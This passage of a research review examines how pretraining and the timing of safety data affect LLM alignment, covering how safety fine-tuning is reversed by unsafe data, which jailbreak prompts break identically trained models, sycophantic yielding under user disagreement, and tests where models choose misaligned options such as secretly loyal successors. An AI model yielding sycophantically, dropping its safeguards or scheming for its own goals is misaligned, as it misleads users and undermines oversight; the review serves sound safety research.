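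None of these comparisons includes the base model, because even the earliest checkpoint had already trained on a third of the data. The lower loss could also mean that the earlier checkpoints' answers were more predictable, or that the later checkpoints had had more training on that kind of answer.

The second prediction, called rebound, was that a more thoroughly aligned model returns faster towards its pretraining distribution. Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe replies and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe replies started out safer, but they deteriorated faster and ended up less safe. The decline then levelled off, supposedly because the models were now close to that distribution. Experiments with positive and negative film reviews showed the same pattern, including when the negative reviews came first.

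Rebound was stronger in larger models, and in checkpoints of the small model TinyLlama that were pretrained on more text. The TinyLlama result is the closest test of the claim that the amount of pretraining data matters. But Springer and colleagues found that longer pretraining makes models easier to damage by fine-tuning in general. This could explain the TinyLlama result even if nothing pulls models back towards the pretraining distribution.

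### A return to pretraining, or an easy reversal

Training on unsafe replies itself pushes a model strongly towards unsafe behaviour, so the rebound experiments can't show how much pretraining contributed. *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (2024) gives an explanation for the rebound that doesn't involve the size of the pretraining set. It trained Llama-2-7B on preferences with the labels flipped, so that a statement like "I hate new ideas" became the preferred one. The loss fell much faster in a model that had already learned the original preferences than in the base model. The first round of training had taught the model to separate the two kinds of statement well, which let it quickly learn to prefer the other kind.

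Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, worked out how supervised fine-tuning changes the probability *P* that a model gives an aligned reply. For replies of a single token, the simplest version of their result is

change in *P* ∝ *P*(1 − *P*) [(1 − *P*) Σ *b*ᵢ² − *P* Σ *a*ᵢ² + Σ (*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) *d*ᵢ],

where *a*ᵢ is the share of reply *i* among the model's aligned replies, *b*ᵢ its share among the other replies, and *d*ᵢ its share in the new training data. The last sum is the push from the data. The first two terms depend only on the current model, and together they are what Huang and colleagues call the rebound force.

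Suppose *P* is 0.9 and the unaligned replies are spread evenly over ten options. If the aligned replies are also spread evenly over ten options, the first two terms add up to −0.08. If the model always refuses in the same words, they add up to −0.89, so the pull away from alignment is 11 times as strong. The formula doesn't include the pretraining distribution or the amount of pretraining data. It is also symmetrical, so a model that nearly always misbehaves gets a similar pull towards good behaviour.

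Huang and colleagues' experiments fit this account. Safety-trained models quickly lost their safety when trained on unsafe data, and misaligned models recovered within a few steps of training on benign data. Safety also faded faster when the safety examples had been repetitive. This happened even when the second dataset was Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. But the researchers had fine-tuned all the models on Alpaca before the safety training, so the models were returning to earlier training data. The Alpaca result is therefore not clear evidence that models revert without unsafe data.

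The reversed models also differed from the original ones. Huang and colleagues picked reversed checkpoints whose scores matched the starting level and repeated the first round of training on them. The longer the first round had originally lasted, the faster the models relearned. If reversal had simply returned the models to the pretraining distribution, this difference would have disappeared. The theory assumes that training on one example keeps affecting other examples in roughly the same way. Nobody has measured the two forces directly in a language model.

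In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured how close fine-tuned assistants were to their pretrained models. They fine-tuned two assistants on 3,000 harmless examples, choosing those with either the largest gradients or gradients near the median. After training on the large-gradient examples, Qwen-2.5-7B's predictions were closer to its base model's (a divergence of 0.14, against 0.18 with the median examples) and further from the original assistant's (0.25 against 0.17). The large-gradient examples also weakened its safety more. But they mostly had very short answers, unlike an assistant's usual wordy ones, so the movement may be partly a change of format. Their gradients pointed more towards the base model's weights than the median examples' gradients did, but only slightly and only in the last layer.

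The clearest evidence against models reverting to their pretrained level of alignment comes from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which further fine-tuned post-trained models on benign data meant to improve their abilities. Whatever their pretraining mix, the models stayed roughly as aligned as post-training had left them. Later training can easily reverse alignment when it pushes in that direction, but the evidence that models generally revert to their pretrained behaviour is weak.

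### The fingerprint of a pretraining run

Pretraining can also shape the finished model without pulling it back towards its pretrained behaviour, if the same post-training affects different base models differently. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 150 models built on the DataDecide suite. The base models had a billion weights each and came from 25 data recipes, with three pretraining seeds per recipe. Each went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation twice, with the examples in a different order each time.

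Each model then answered 3,212 prompts that disguise a harmful request, 20 times each. The share of answers that were not refusals, prompt by prompt, forms the model's profile. To compare two profiles, the researchers calculated their correlation *r* and corrected it for the noise of having only 20 answers per prompt:

corrected correlation = *r* / √(ρ₁ρ₂),

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ measure how well each model's profile agrees with itself when half of the answers are compared with the other half, adjusted to the full 20 answers. If both are 0.95, for example, a raw correlation of 0.90 becomes 0.947.

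| What the two models share | Average corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data recipe, but different pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the run nor the data recipe | 0.779 |

All the models had the same post-training recipe, so even the last pair shared that. Changing the pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and also changing the data lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same for all 25 recipes. The gap between the first two rows was slightly larger in models with 150 and 300 million weights, and it remained when the researchers replaced the safety data for one recipe.

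A model's profile always identified which of the 75 pretraining runs had produced the model, and 50 random prompts were enough to do this 98 per cent of the time. For unfamiliar runs, profiles identified the data recipe in only 24 of 50 cases, even with nearly all the prompts.

A shared random seed doesn't explain why models from the same pretraining run match so closely. Chang and colleagues repeated one model's pretraining twice with the same starting weights and data order. After post-training, models from these repeated runs correlated at 0.844, compared with 0.814 for runs of the same recipe with different seeds and 0.985 for models from a single run. Sharing only the starting weights or only the data order made no detectable difference.

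The repeated runs diverged because parallel computation on GPUs is not exactly reproducible. In a separate test, the weights of two runs with the same seed differed by about 2.5 parts per million after the first step, and by 2 per cent after 100 steps. By the end of training, such differences had changed which harmful prompts the model failed to refuse. In Hubinger's terms, this is high path dependence, at least for individual prompts.

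The data recipe explained 49 per cent of the variation in models' average failure rates, the pretraining run 32 per cent and the post-training seed 19 per cent. The recipe's share is uncertain, with a range of 12 to 70 per cent, but a developer who filters data can reasonably hope to make failures rarer. Which prompts still cause failures would depend largely on chance differences between pretraining runs, which filtering doesn't control. Testing only one model per recipe is also risky, because it ranked two recipes in the wrong order 23 per cent of the time.

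The study used an automatic judge that missed many refusals and put the average failure rate at 53 per cent, which an audit lowered to 28 per cent. If the judge made the same mistakes on similar answers, models from the same run would look more alike than they were. The researchers therefore labelled 1,200 answers from four models themselves. The gap between the first two kinds of pair was still 0.156, with an uncertainty range of 0.04 to 0.29. A more important limit is that no model had more than a billion weights.

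### Which questions make a model yield

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* seems to point the other way. It covers 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages, each running from a base model to a released one. The researchers showed each checkpoint a short moral account and wrote its first verdict for it, so that all checkpoints started from the same answer. A user then either disagreed or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. For each of 240 accounts, the researchers measured how much more likely the model was to switch after disagreement than after a neutral remark. Together, these differences form the model's pattern of yielding.

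Some verdicts are so weakly held that a model drops them after any remark. To avoid counting this as sycophancy, the study first predicted the finished model's pattern from an earlier checkpoint's answers without pressure. It then added that checkpoint's own pattern of yielding and measured the improvement on accounts held back from the fitting:

score = 1 − (error with the pattern added) / (error from neutral answers alone).

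If neutral answers leave an error of 100 and the base model's pattern reduces it to 85, the base model scores 0.15. That was the highest base-model score for the six finished models the study compared most closely. On factual claims, the highest was 0.22. The same models' preference-optimisation checkpoints scored between 0.85 and 0.98.

The base model could score poorly just because it is many training steps away from the finished one, so the study also compared models that different developers had trained from the same base. The best of these scored at most 0.44. In one account, someone gives peanut cookies to a friend with a deadly allergy. When a user disagreed with Hermes-3's verdict on this account, the probability that the model would change it rose from 12 to 94 per cent. For Meta's own assistant, trained from the same Llama base, the probability rose only from 49 to 60 per cent.

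Post-training therefore had a large effect on where these models yield. Testing Tülu-3 70B's preference-optimisation checkpoint would identify 90 per cent of the model's most sensitive accounts, while testing a sibling would identify only 50 per cent.

The exception is a group of five OLMo-3 7B models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without supervised fine-tuning. For these, the base model scored between 0.33 and 0.94. The score was highest for the model trained on mathematics, perhaps because learning to solve equations doesn't require much change in how a model reacts to disagreement. The exception is weaker in chat format, where the scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.76.

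### Why both results can hold

Chang and colleagues kept the post-training recipe nearly fixed and changed the base model, so any large differences had to come from the base model. The sycophancy study's sibling comparison kept the base model fixed, changed the post-training, and got the opposite result. Both results follow if a finished model's weak points depend on the combination of base model and post-training.

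Suppose that each combination of two base models and two post-training recipes produces a different set of weak points:

| | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model A | Prompts 1–10 | Prompts 11–20 |
| Base model B | Prompts 21–30 | Prompts 31–40 |

A researcher who tests different base models with only recipe 1 will attribute every difference to the base model, while one who tests different recipes on only base model A will attribute every difference to the recipe. Neither could predict the weak points from the base model alone. The fingerprint study replaced the safety data, but that doesn't settle the question, because the gap it reports is between models trained on the same safety data.

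The measures also differ, because a correlation between two finished models includes everything they have in common, while the sycophancy score excludes whatever neutral answers already predict. On the three training routes examined in detail, neutral answers during pretraining could explain 30 to 45 per cent of the variation in the finished model's pattern. If neutral answers explained 40 per cent and the base model's pattern scored 0.15, the base model would account for 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.60, or 49 per cent of the variation. The score can therefore be low even when the finished model inherits much of its pattern from pretraining.

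Base models can also differ in ways their behaviour doesn't reveal. Before post-training, a model may refuse almost nothing, so its refusals can't be used to predict which prompts the finished model will fail on, even if its weights make some failures more likely. In the sycophancy study, adding the base model's internal activations to the prediction raised the score by 0.07 to 0.18, which suggests that they contain such hidden information, although unrelated models' activations could supply part of the gain. Similarly, the cue-following circuit already exists in base models, but post-training changes the signals that reach it.

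In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B on their own and each other's instruction data, with three seeds for each combination. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality". Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. On a scale where 0 means overlapping groups and 1 means clearly separate ones, grouping by base model scored 0.10 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.03.

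Both scores are low, so most of the variation followed neither grouping. The two base models differ in architecture as well as pretraining data. In one test of whether beliefs distort logical reasoning, both base models were close to neutral, but fine-tuning each on its own data gave them opposite biases. Most models kept the direction associated with their base after the fine-tuning data was swapped. This matches the combination described in the table, where fine-tuning brings out a bias and the base model influences its direction.

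How much each factor matters depends partly on how different the alternatives are. Reordering the same post-training examples is a tiny change, while replacing one company's entire post-training with another's is a large one. Behaviour or model size could also explain some of the difference, because the fingerprint concerns refusals in small models and the sycophancy comparisons concern yielding in models with 7 to 70 billion weights. A fair comparison would apply several realistic post-training recipes to models from several pretraining runs on the same data, and test the same behaviour in all of them.

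### When pretraining leaves its trace

Neither study shows when during pretraining the finished model's weak points are decided. Chang and colleagues post-trained only the final checkpoint of each run. Although the weights of repeated runs diverge from the first step, two runs could be interchangeable for most of pretraining and acquire different weak points near the end. Chang and colleagues cite evidence that late data can matter. Branches of one run that differed only in the last 1 per cent of tokens refused differently after identical post-training.

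The sycophancy study tested early checkpoints as they were, without putting each one through the same post-training. In most lineages, even neighbouring pretraining checkpoints had little in common in their patterns of behaviour, with typical scores of 0.01 to 0.13. The exceptions were the two K2-Horizon models, whose patterns persisted through midtraining, with typical scores of 0.60 and 0.43, but still predicted little about the finished models.

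It is easier to identify when the overall amount of yielding develops, but the timing differs between models. In OLMo-3 7B, the extra probability of switching under disagreement rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of midtraining, just as instruction data entered the mix. In Apertus it stayed low until supervised fine-tuning, and in K2-Horizon it was already present at the first published checkpoint.

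To find out when the fingerprint forms, researchers could split a single pretraining run at several points, let the copies diverge, and give them all identical post-training. If copies that split after 10 per cent of pretraining still failed on the same prompts, the fingerprint would have formed early. If only copies that split near the end did so, it would have formed late, and intervening early would achieve little.

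## Experiments that vary when safety data arrives

According to the argument for early intervention, safety data has to arrive before the relevant structures form. Researchers can test this by adding safety data at different points in training and comparing the finished models, without knowing where those structures are.

Changing only the timing is hard, though. Suppose safety text makes up 1 per cent of a 500-billion-token pretraining run, or 5 billion tokens. If a developer adds it only during the last tenth of the run, still at 1 per cent, the model trains on just 0.5 billion tokens of it. Keeping the total at 5 billion would mean raising the share to 10 per cent. A late start therefore means either less safety text or a higher concentration of it, and often a lower learning rate too.

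### Starting after 0, 20 or 60 per cent of pretraining

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens each. The researchers rewrote harmful web pages to explain why the content was dangerous, and turned the most harmful ones into requests followed by refusals. In some models they also inserted a special tag at random points in harmful text. Depending on the model, these interventions began at the start of pretraining, after 20 per cent of it, after 60 per cent, or never. Until they began, the model saw only text rated as safe.

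The best starting point depended on how the model chose its words. In ordinary sampling, it picked each token at random from the ten most probable. The alternative, a search called SafeBeam, develops ten partial answers at once. For each one, the model estimates the probability that the tag would come next, which amounts to guessing whether the text so far is harmful. SafeBeam repeatedly discards the half with the highest probabilities and continues with the rest.

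| Test | Safest start, ordinary sampling | Safest start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model completing harmful text | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| Harmful requests after instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| The same after further fine-tuning on mathematics | 20%, with 0% also good | 0% |
| Requests with a suffix optimised to break the model | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

The model that never received the interventions was the least safe base model under ordinary sampling, although it had seen the cleanest text. Starting the interventions 60 per cent of the way through pretraining was among the best choices until the researchers fine-tuned the models on mathematics, so some of its benefit may have been easier to lose. Starting early caused no obvious loss of capability. Average accuracy on capability tests was 37.2 per cent with a start at 0 per cent and 35.6 per cent with a start at 60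 per cent.

Probes on the final layer separated harmful from safe text most cleanly when the interventions began at the start of training. The advantage was slight without the tag and much clearer with it, but learning to predict the tag is almost the same classification task that the probe performs. Under ordinary sampling, the models with the cleanest separation were not the safest, which is another case of a model representing harm without acting on that representation.

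The main confound is the amount of intervention data. The interventions ran for 600 billion tokens in the earliest condition, 480 billion in the next and 240 billion in the latest. The researchers argue that timing must also matter, because safety did not rise steadily with the amount. This rules out the explanation that more data is always better, but there could be a best amount, and the runs that started at 20 or 60 per cent might simply have come closer to it.

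The experiment also doesn't test the case that matters most for the early-intervention argument, in which a model first forms harmful structures from unfiltered text and a later intervention has to undo them. Every delayed model began with safe text, so the results show that a developer can wait to add safety data after such a start, but not that late safety data can repair a model that began with unfiltered text.

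### The same text from the start or only at the end

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same safety text, one early in training and the other later, after it had trained on ordinary, unfiltered data. They selected about a tenth of the documents in a 500-billion-token corpus, including every document that a classifier rated as harmful. Another model then wrote a first-person comment on each selected document, judging its content by a written list of principles, or constitution. The comments averaged 53 tokens and totaled 2.7 billion.

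One model with 3 billion weights trained on documents with the comments from the first token of pretraining. Another trained on the same documents without comments until midtraining, when it processed them again with the comments added and learned only from the comments. Both models therefore learned from the same tokens and then had the same post-training.

The early model did better than the late one on questions about values. One test consisted of moral dilemmas, such as whether an AI that discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug should report them or hide them so that patients keep the drug. The early model chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the late model, which did no better than a model that had never seen the comments. The early model also scored 14 points higher than the late one on the harder questions about the constitution.

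The result was different for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with a harmful request. The late model resisted them as well as the early one or slightly better, so starting at the first token gave no advantage here. Minder and colleagues suggest that recent exposure strengthens the refusals learned in post-training.

Like the weak points of finished models, the early advantage on dilemmas depended on post-training as well as pretraining. It appeared when the post-training answers were written in the same reflective voice as the comments, but mostly disappeared when the original answers from the source datasets were used.

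Further fine-tuning on chemistry texts weakened the values of all the models, but the early model kept its lead. It was not clearly better at staying resistant to jailbreaks. On one set of direct harmful requests, the share that succeeded rose from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent across the models. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples, one for every 20 chemistry examples, brought it back to about 2 per cent. A small share of safety data in later training could therefore preserve this behaviour, regardless of when the models had first seen such data.

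This is the strongest evidence so far that an early start can matter, but it has two weaknesses. The late model was trained on the comments in a more concentrated form while its learning rate was falling, so timing alone may not explain the difference. The researchers also measured values by the probabilities the models gave to fixed options, because models this small often hedged or refused when writing freely. In a smaller version with 1.7 billion weights and 100 billion tokens, the advantage on dilemmas was only about 4 points. Minder and colleagues conclude that the benefit grows with scale, but two sizes with one pretraining run per condition are weak evidence of a trend.

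### Text about how AI systems behave

*Alignment Pretraining* varied a narrower kind of text, descriptions of AI systems behaving well or badly. It pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. It removed most discussion of AI from one model's data, and for others it added invented articles, stories and research papers in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice and took either the aligned or the misaligned option.

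The test consisted of similar choices, such as whether an AI designing its successor should make it loyal to its developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The base model trained on unchanged data chose the misaligned option 45 per cent of the time. Removing discussion of AI lowered this to 31 per cent, and adding text about aligned AI, at about 1 per cent of the data, lowered it to 9 per cent. On questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents, the same additions lowered the rate from 40 to 6 per cent, so the models had not just memorised answers.

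To study timing, the researchers added the text throughout, only during midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens at the end. The table shows the share of misaligned choices before and after identical post-training.

| When the text arrived | Amount of added text | Aligned AI: base model | Aligned AI: assistant | Misaligned AI: base model | Misaligned AI: assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
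| Never | None | 45% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion tokens | 9% | 13% | 51% | 27% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6% | 24% | 67% | 45% |
| Final billion tokens only | 0.5 billion | 1% | 15% | 74% | 46% |

In the base models, later text had the larger effect in both directions, although there was at most a tenth as much of it. After post-training, the model that had seen text about aligned AI throughout did best, choosing the misaligned option 13 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for the model that saw it only at the very end. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, both chose that option about 9 per cent of the time. A developer who tested only the base models would conclude that it is best to wait until the end.

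Post-training undid much more of the benefit from midtraining, raising the rate from 6 to 24 per cent. Late timing can't explain this, since the text in the final billion tokens came even later and its benefit lasted better. The two late models saw the same amount of text about aligned AI, but it made up about 1 per cent of the midtraining data and half of the final billion tokens, so concentration may explain the difference. The final stage also added a round of training in which the learning rate rose again to three-quarters of its original peak.

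The results for misaligned AI are harder to reconcile with early lock-in. After post-training, a model that had read about misbehaving AI throughout pretraining made misaligned choices 27 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for a model that had seen no added text. The same kind of text made the assistant worse when it was added only late in training. The researchers suggest that early examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. But each condition had only one pretraining run, which is weak evidence for such a surprising result.

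Fine-tuning on subtly harmful advice produced emergent misalignment whatever the pretraining mix, even when the mix included added text about aligned AI. Ordinary training can also produce low rates of misaligned choices. The released assistant version of Olmo 3 7B chose the misaligned option 15 per cent of the time without a system prompt, although it had much more pretraining and a more elaborate post-training recipe than the models in the experiment.

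### Changing only the last 500 million tokens

If late pretraining text can have large effects, two models that behave alike after supervised fine-tuning may still differ because of the last text they were pretrained on. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) tested this by continuing pretraining from one checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B, taken after 49 billion tokens, in six branches of 500 million tokens each. Two branches used differently filtered web text, and the other four used mathematics, synthetic educational text, discussions of how AI should behave, or safety text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and criticism or revision of those answers.

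All six branches then had the same supervised fine-tuning, which taught them to refuse harmful requests. They refused at similar rates afterwards. Next came preference optimisation on general helpfulness data, which made all of them refuse less. Lu and colleagues call this loss refusal erosion:

E = (refusal rate after supervised fine-tuning) − (refusal rate after the next stage).

A branch's protection is the erosion in the ordinary web branch minus that branch's erosion. The table shows erosion on three sets of harmful requests, in percentage points.

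| Harmful requests from | Erosion, web branch | Erosion, safety branch | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

The web branch's average refusal rate fell 32.2 points, from 89.5 to 57.3 per cent, while the safety branch's fell 24.0 points, from 88.2 to 64.2 per cent. The safety branch ended 6.9 points higher. The difference in erosion is larger, at 8.2 points, because the safety branch started 1.3 points lower.

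Three of the other branches kept significantly fewer refusals than the safety branch, and only the synthetic educational text gave some protection. The discussions of AI behaviour contained more explicit refusal phrases than the safety text but gave no consistent benefit, so the protection doesn't seem to come from learning to write phrases like "I cannot".

To test whether order mattered, Lu and colleagues trained two further branches on the same 500 million tokens of safety text and 500 million tokens of web text, in opposite orders. Refusal fell by an average of 20.9 points in the branch trained on the safety text last and 35.9 points in the branch trained on it first. The 500 million tokens of ordinary web text were enough to erase the benefit. This is the opposite of what we would expect from early lock-in, at least over such a short stretch of training.

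The protection also appeared when the researchers replaced preference optimisation with reinforcement learning on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both branches learned to answer correctly about 59 per cent of the time, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 in the safety branch. The two branches' weights had changed by almost the same amount during preference optimisation, so a smaller overall update doesn't explain why the safety branch kept more of its refusals. A probe along the refusal direction did not clearly separate the branches either, so it is still unknown what the safety text changed inside the model.

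The effect shrank when the same window came after more pretraining. On the original prompts, before the researchers removed those that overlapped with the safety text, protection was 9.1 points after 49 billion tokens, 3.0 points (standard deviation 4.5) after 504 billion, and about 0.5 points after 4 trillion. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the window's shrinking share of all the text the model had seen, which fell from about 1 per cent to about 0.01 per cent. Shortening the window at the 49-billion-token checkpoint also weakened the effect, which fits their explanation.

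Preference optimisation also eroded refusals less in the longer-trained models. From the 4-trillion-token checkpoint, both branches still refused about 84 or 85 per cent of harmful requests afterwards, far more than either branch from the early checkpoint. The window's share and the maturity of the model changed together, so either could explain the decline. If the share explains it, the method would need much more text in a full-length run. One per cent of Olmo 3 7B's main pretraining stage would be 59 billion tokens, about 270 times the size of this experiment's safety corpus.

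The safety branch also refused more harmless requests that only looked dangerous, and scored 0.9 points lower on capability tests. When a classifier rated how harmful the answers were, there was at most a weak difference. Lu and colleagues therefore describe the result as a broad tendency to refuse that survives better, rather than a better ability to tell which requests are harmful.

### Mixing post-training data into pretraining

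Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, also looked at how well a model keeps what post-training taught it. They mixed some of the later post-training data into pretraining, which they call early exposure. Their models had 135 million or 1 billion weights and went through three stages:

1. They trained on general web text, with or without some of the post-training data.
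2. They trained on a specialised dataset, such as texts about music.
3. They trained on something else, such as chemistry, which tends to make a model forget the second stage.

In one experiment, the researchers varied the share of the music data that the model saw during pretraining from none to all of it, then trained every model on music until it stopped improving. At that point, the loss on music was nearly the same whatever the share. After the chemistry stage, however, models with more early exposure had a lower loss on music. The benefit of early exposure showed only after further training, as with the protected refusals in Lu and colleagues' safety branch.

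Models with early exposure had seen more music data in total, so the researchers ran a second experiment in which every model saw each music text exactly once. They divided the texts between pretraining and post-training in different proportions. Saving all of them for post-training gave the best result immediately afterwards. Moving some into pretraining made that result worse, but the model retained more after it was trained on chemistry.

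Feng and colleagues conclude that the best split puts some of the safety data in pretraining and some in post-training. This split is a compromise between safety at release and retention after fine-tuning, which they report kept improving as the share in pretraining rose. A developer who cares only about the released model would save the data for post-training, while one who expects users to fine-tune the model would move some of the data into pretraining.

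Feng and colleagues explain the benefit with a two-layer linear network that learns features in order of strength. Some features matter only for the specialised data, and general text never activates them. If such a feature has strength β in the specialised data, and that data makes up a share α of pretraining, its effective strength during pretraining is

α × β.

Suppose the network learns every feature with an effective strength above 0.2 before pretraining ends. A specialised feature with strength 10 is learned if its data makes up 3 per cent of the mix, because its effective strength is then 0.03 × 10 = 0.3. It is not learned at 1 per cent, where its effective strength is 0.1, or without early exposure, where it is zero.

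A feature's strength is the product of its strengths in the two layers, as in the toy model of the induction circuit. If both are zero, neither layer receives a gradient, so post-training can't create the feature. Post-training instead has to adjust features that general text also uses, and the next round of fine-tuning overwrites those. A specialised feature survives because the later data never activates it.

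On this account, as in the two-pathway network, early structure lasts because nothing in later training pushes to change it. The theory simplifies a good deal, since strengths in a real network are rarely exactly zero and post-training can usually build on something. It also implies that models with early exposure should do better straight after post-training, when they have more features to use, but in the experiment they did only about as well as models without it.

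The benefit appeared in all four dataset combinations tried with the smaller models. In models with 1 billion weights, it appeared for music and for a modern instruction mix that included some safety examples, but not clearly for an older instruction dataset. The researchers found a related pattern in the released OLMo 2 7B without changing its pretraining. After the assistant was trained on chemistry, forgetting was about a quarter as large for instruction examples that the base model already predicted well as for unfamiliar ones that the assistant had learned equally well.

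These experiments measured loss on text, not refusals or harmful answers. The results are evidence for including safety data in pretraining only if models retain safe behaviour in the same way as they retain knowledge of music.

### What "early" means in each experiment

The five studies seem to disagree, partly because they use "early" and "late" for different things.

| Study | Earlier condition | Later condition | Outcome | Equal amounts of data? |
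|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* | From the first token | After 20% or 60% of pretraining | Harmful answers, resistance to attacks | No |
| Minder and colleagues | From the first token | Only in midtraining | Values, resistance to jailbreaks | Yes |
| *Alignment Pretraining* | Throughout pretraining | Only in midtraining or the final billion tokens | Choices in AI dilemmas | No |
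| Lu and colleagues | Just before the last 500 million tokens | In the last 500 million tokens | Refusals lost in later training | Yes |
| Feng and colleagues | Mixed into pretraining | Only in post-training | Loss on specialised text after fine-tuning | Yes, in one experiment |

The labels "early" and "late" can be misleading when experiments are compared. In the order experiment by Lu and colleagues, safety text in the final window counted as "late" because post-training came next. That window came after about 49 billion tokens, just over 1 per cent of the way to OLMo 2 1B's 4-trillion-token checkpoint. The "early" intervention in the study of starting times, which began after 20 per cent of pretraining, came after more tokens than that, at 120 billion.

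Feng and colleagues use "early exposure" to mean mixing data into pretraining, at any point, instead of saving it for afterwards. A developer who added safety data only in the last tenth of pretraining would still be using early exposure in this sense. Feng and colleagues compared exposure during pretraining with exposure afterwards, but did not test whether the first half of pretraining works better than the second.

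In the two experiments that compare safety text throughout training with safety text only at the end, the "early" models also kept receiving safety text until the end. Neither experiment tests whether a model could keep the benefit after seeing safety text only during the first tenth of pretraining. Early lock-in predicts that it could. The order experiment suggests that it might not, though it covers only a billion tokens.

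Given these differences, the results are partly consistent. Safety data in the middle or at the end of pretraining improved refusals and resistance to jailbreaks, while data present from the start improved the values models showed in moral dilemmas, clearly in Minder and colleagues' experiment and slightly in the one on AI discourse. This pattern would make sense if refusal depends mostly on what supervised fine-tuning builds, while judgements about right and wrong draw on representations that begin to form within the first few billion tokens. But this explanation rests on comparing studies that used different data and tests, so it is only a hypothesis, though one worth testing.

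Minder and colleagues and Feng and colleagues cite the study of starting times as evidence that earlier safety interventions work better. Its results support this for the probes and, in most tests, for SafeBeam. But under ordinary sampling, which is closer to how people normally use language models, a delayed start often did best.

None of the experiments supports the claim that safety data must arrive early to have an effect. Text in the final billion tokens cut misaligned choices from 35 to 15 per cent after post-training, and 500 million tokens of safety text protected refusals only when that text came last. The weaker claim that early data helps with some goals has reasonable support. For a developer who already has a base model, the results on late data are more useful, because adding data late doesn't require pretraining the model again.

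Separating the effect of timing from that of amount would take experiments that vary one while holding the other fixed. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) varies the amount but not the timing. It trains three released base models on between 1 million and 1 billion tokens of alignment text, always between pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. Testing timing would require adding a fixed amount at different stages, with the learning rate and the concentration of alignment text in the training data also held fixed.

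### One pretraining run per condition

The studies' error bars mostly leave out variation between pretraining runs. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the error bars cover eight ways of phrasing each question. In the study of starting times, the five seeds seem to cover sampling answers and fitting probes. Lu and colleagues used three seeds for everything after the final window, but trained on each window only once. Minder and colleagues used a single seed.

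The study of 150 models built on DataDecide found that chance differences between pretraining runs can change a finished model's safety. A single run per condition is therefore enough to detect a large effect, but not to rank similar starting times for safety data.

The fall from 45 to 9 per cent in misaligned choices is probably large enough to trust, especially since every model with added text about aligned AI showed a similar fall before post-training. The difference between 13 per cent for text added throughout and 15 per cent for text added at the end is too small to trust. The apparent advantage of starting 20 or 60 per cent of the way through training is also uncertain, because a few unlucky runs could make the middle look best. The researchers rely on that pattern to answer the objection that timing is confounded with the amount of data.

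A single study can also replicate its own results. Feng and colleagues found that retention improved with the share of early data at three dataset sizes, a pattern unlikely to come from chance differences between runs. Lu and colleagues repeated their comparison of web and safety text on Pythia, where the safety branch lost 10.5 points of refusal and the web branch lost 25.3. They did not repeat the order experiment on Pythia, so there is less evidence that safety text must come last than that it helps.

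Cost is the main reason there are so few runs. Each of the 6.9-billion-parameter models took about 20,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $35,000. Branching from a shared checkpoint is much cheaper because most of pretraining happens only once. But all the branches inherit the same early training, so the results may hold only for that one run.

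## Filtering data so that a structure never forms

Most of the timing experiments added safety data to pretraining. Filtering instead removes harmful text, so that the model never learns from it. The usual argument for intervening early, including by filtering, is that later training supposedly can't change a structure once it has formed. But filtering may still be worthwhile even if later training can change the structure, because preventing it from forming makes that change unnecessary.

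### Missing knowledge and suppressed knowledge

Suppose two models fail the same test on dangerous biology. The first had no material on the subject in its training data. The second learned the subject during pretraining, and post-training then suppressed the ability. An attacker can restore the second model's ability by undoing the suppression, which may take very little training if post-training left the underlying ability intact. To give the first model the ability, the attacker has to find suitable material and train the model on it.

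As early as 2020, *RealToxicityPrompts* reported that further pretraining made models less likely to write toxic text unprompted, but that some prompts could still elicit it. The paper also questioned whether a model can ever fully forget toxic pretraining data.

This case for filtering holds even if every structure in the model can still change. The filter would then have to cover the whole run, including midtraining and post-training, because late data could teach the model what the early data lacked. Filtering only the first part of the data would be enough if a model could learn a subject only early in training.

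### Removing biology from 550 billion tokens

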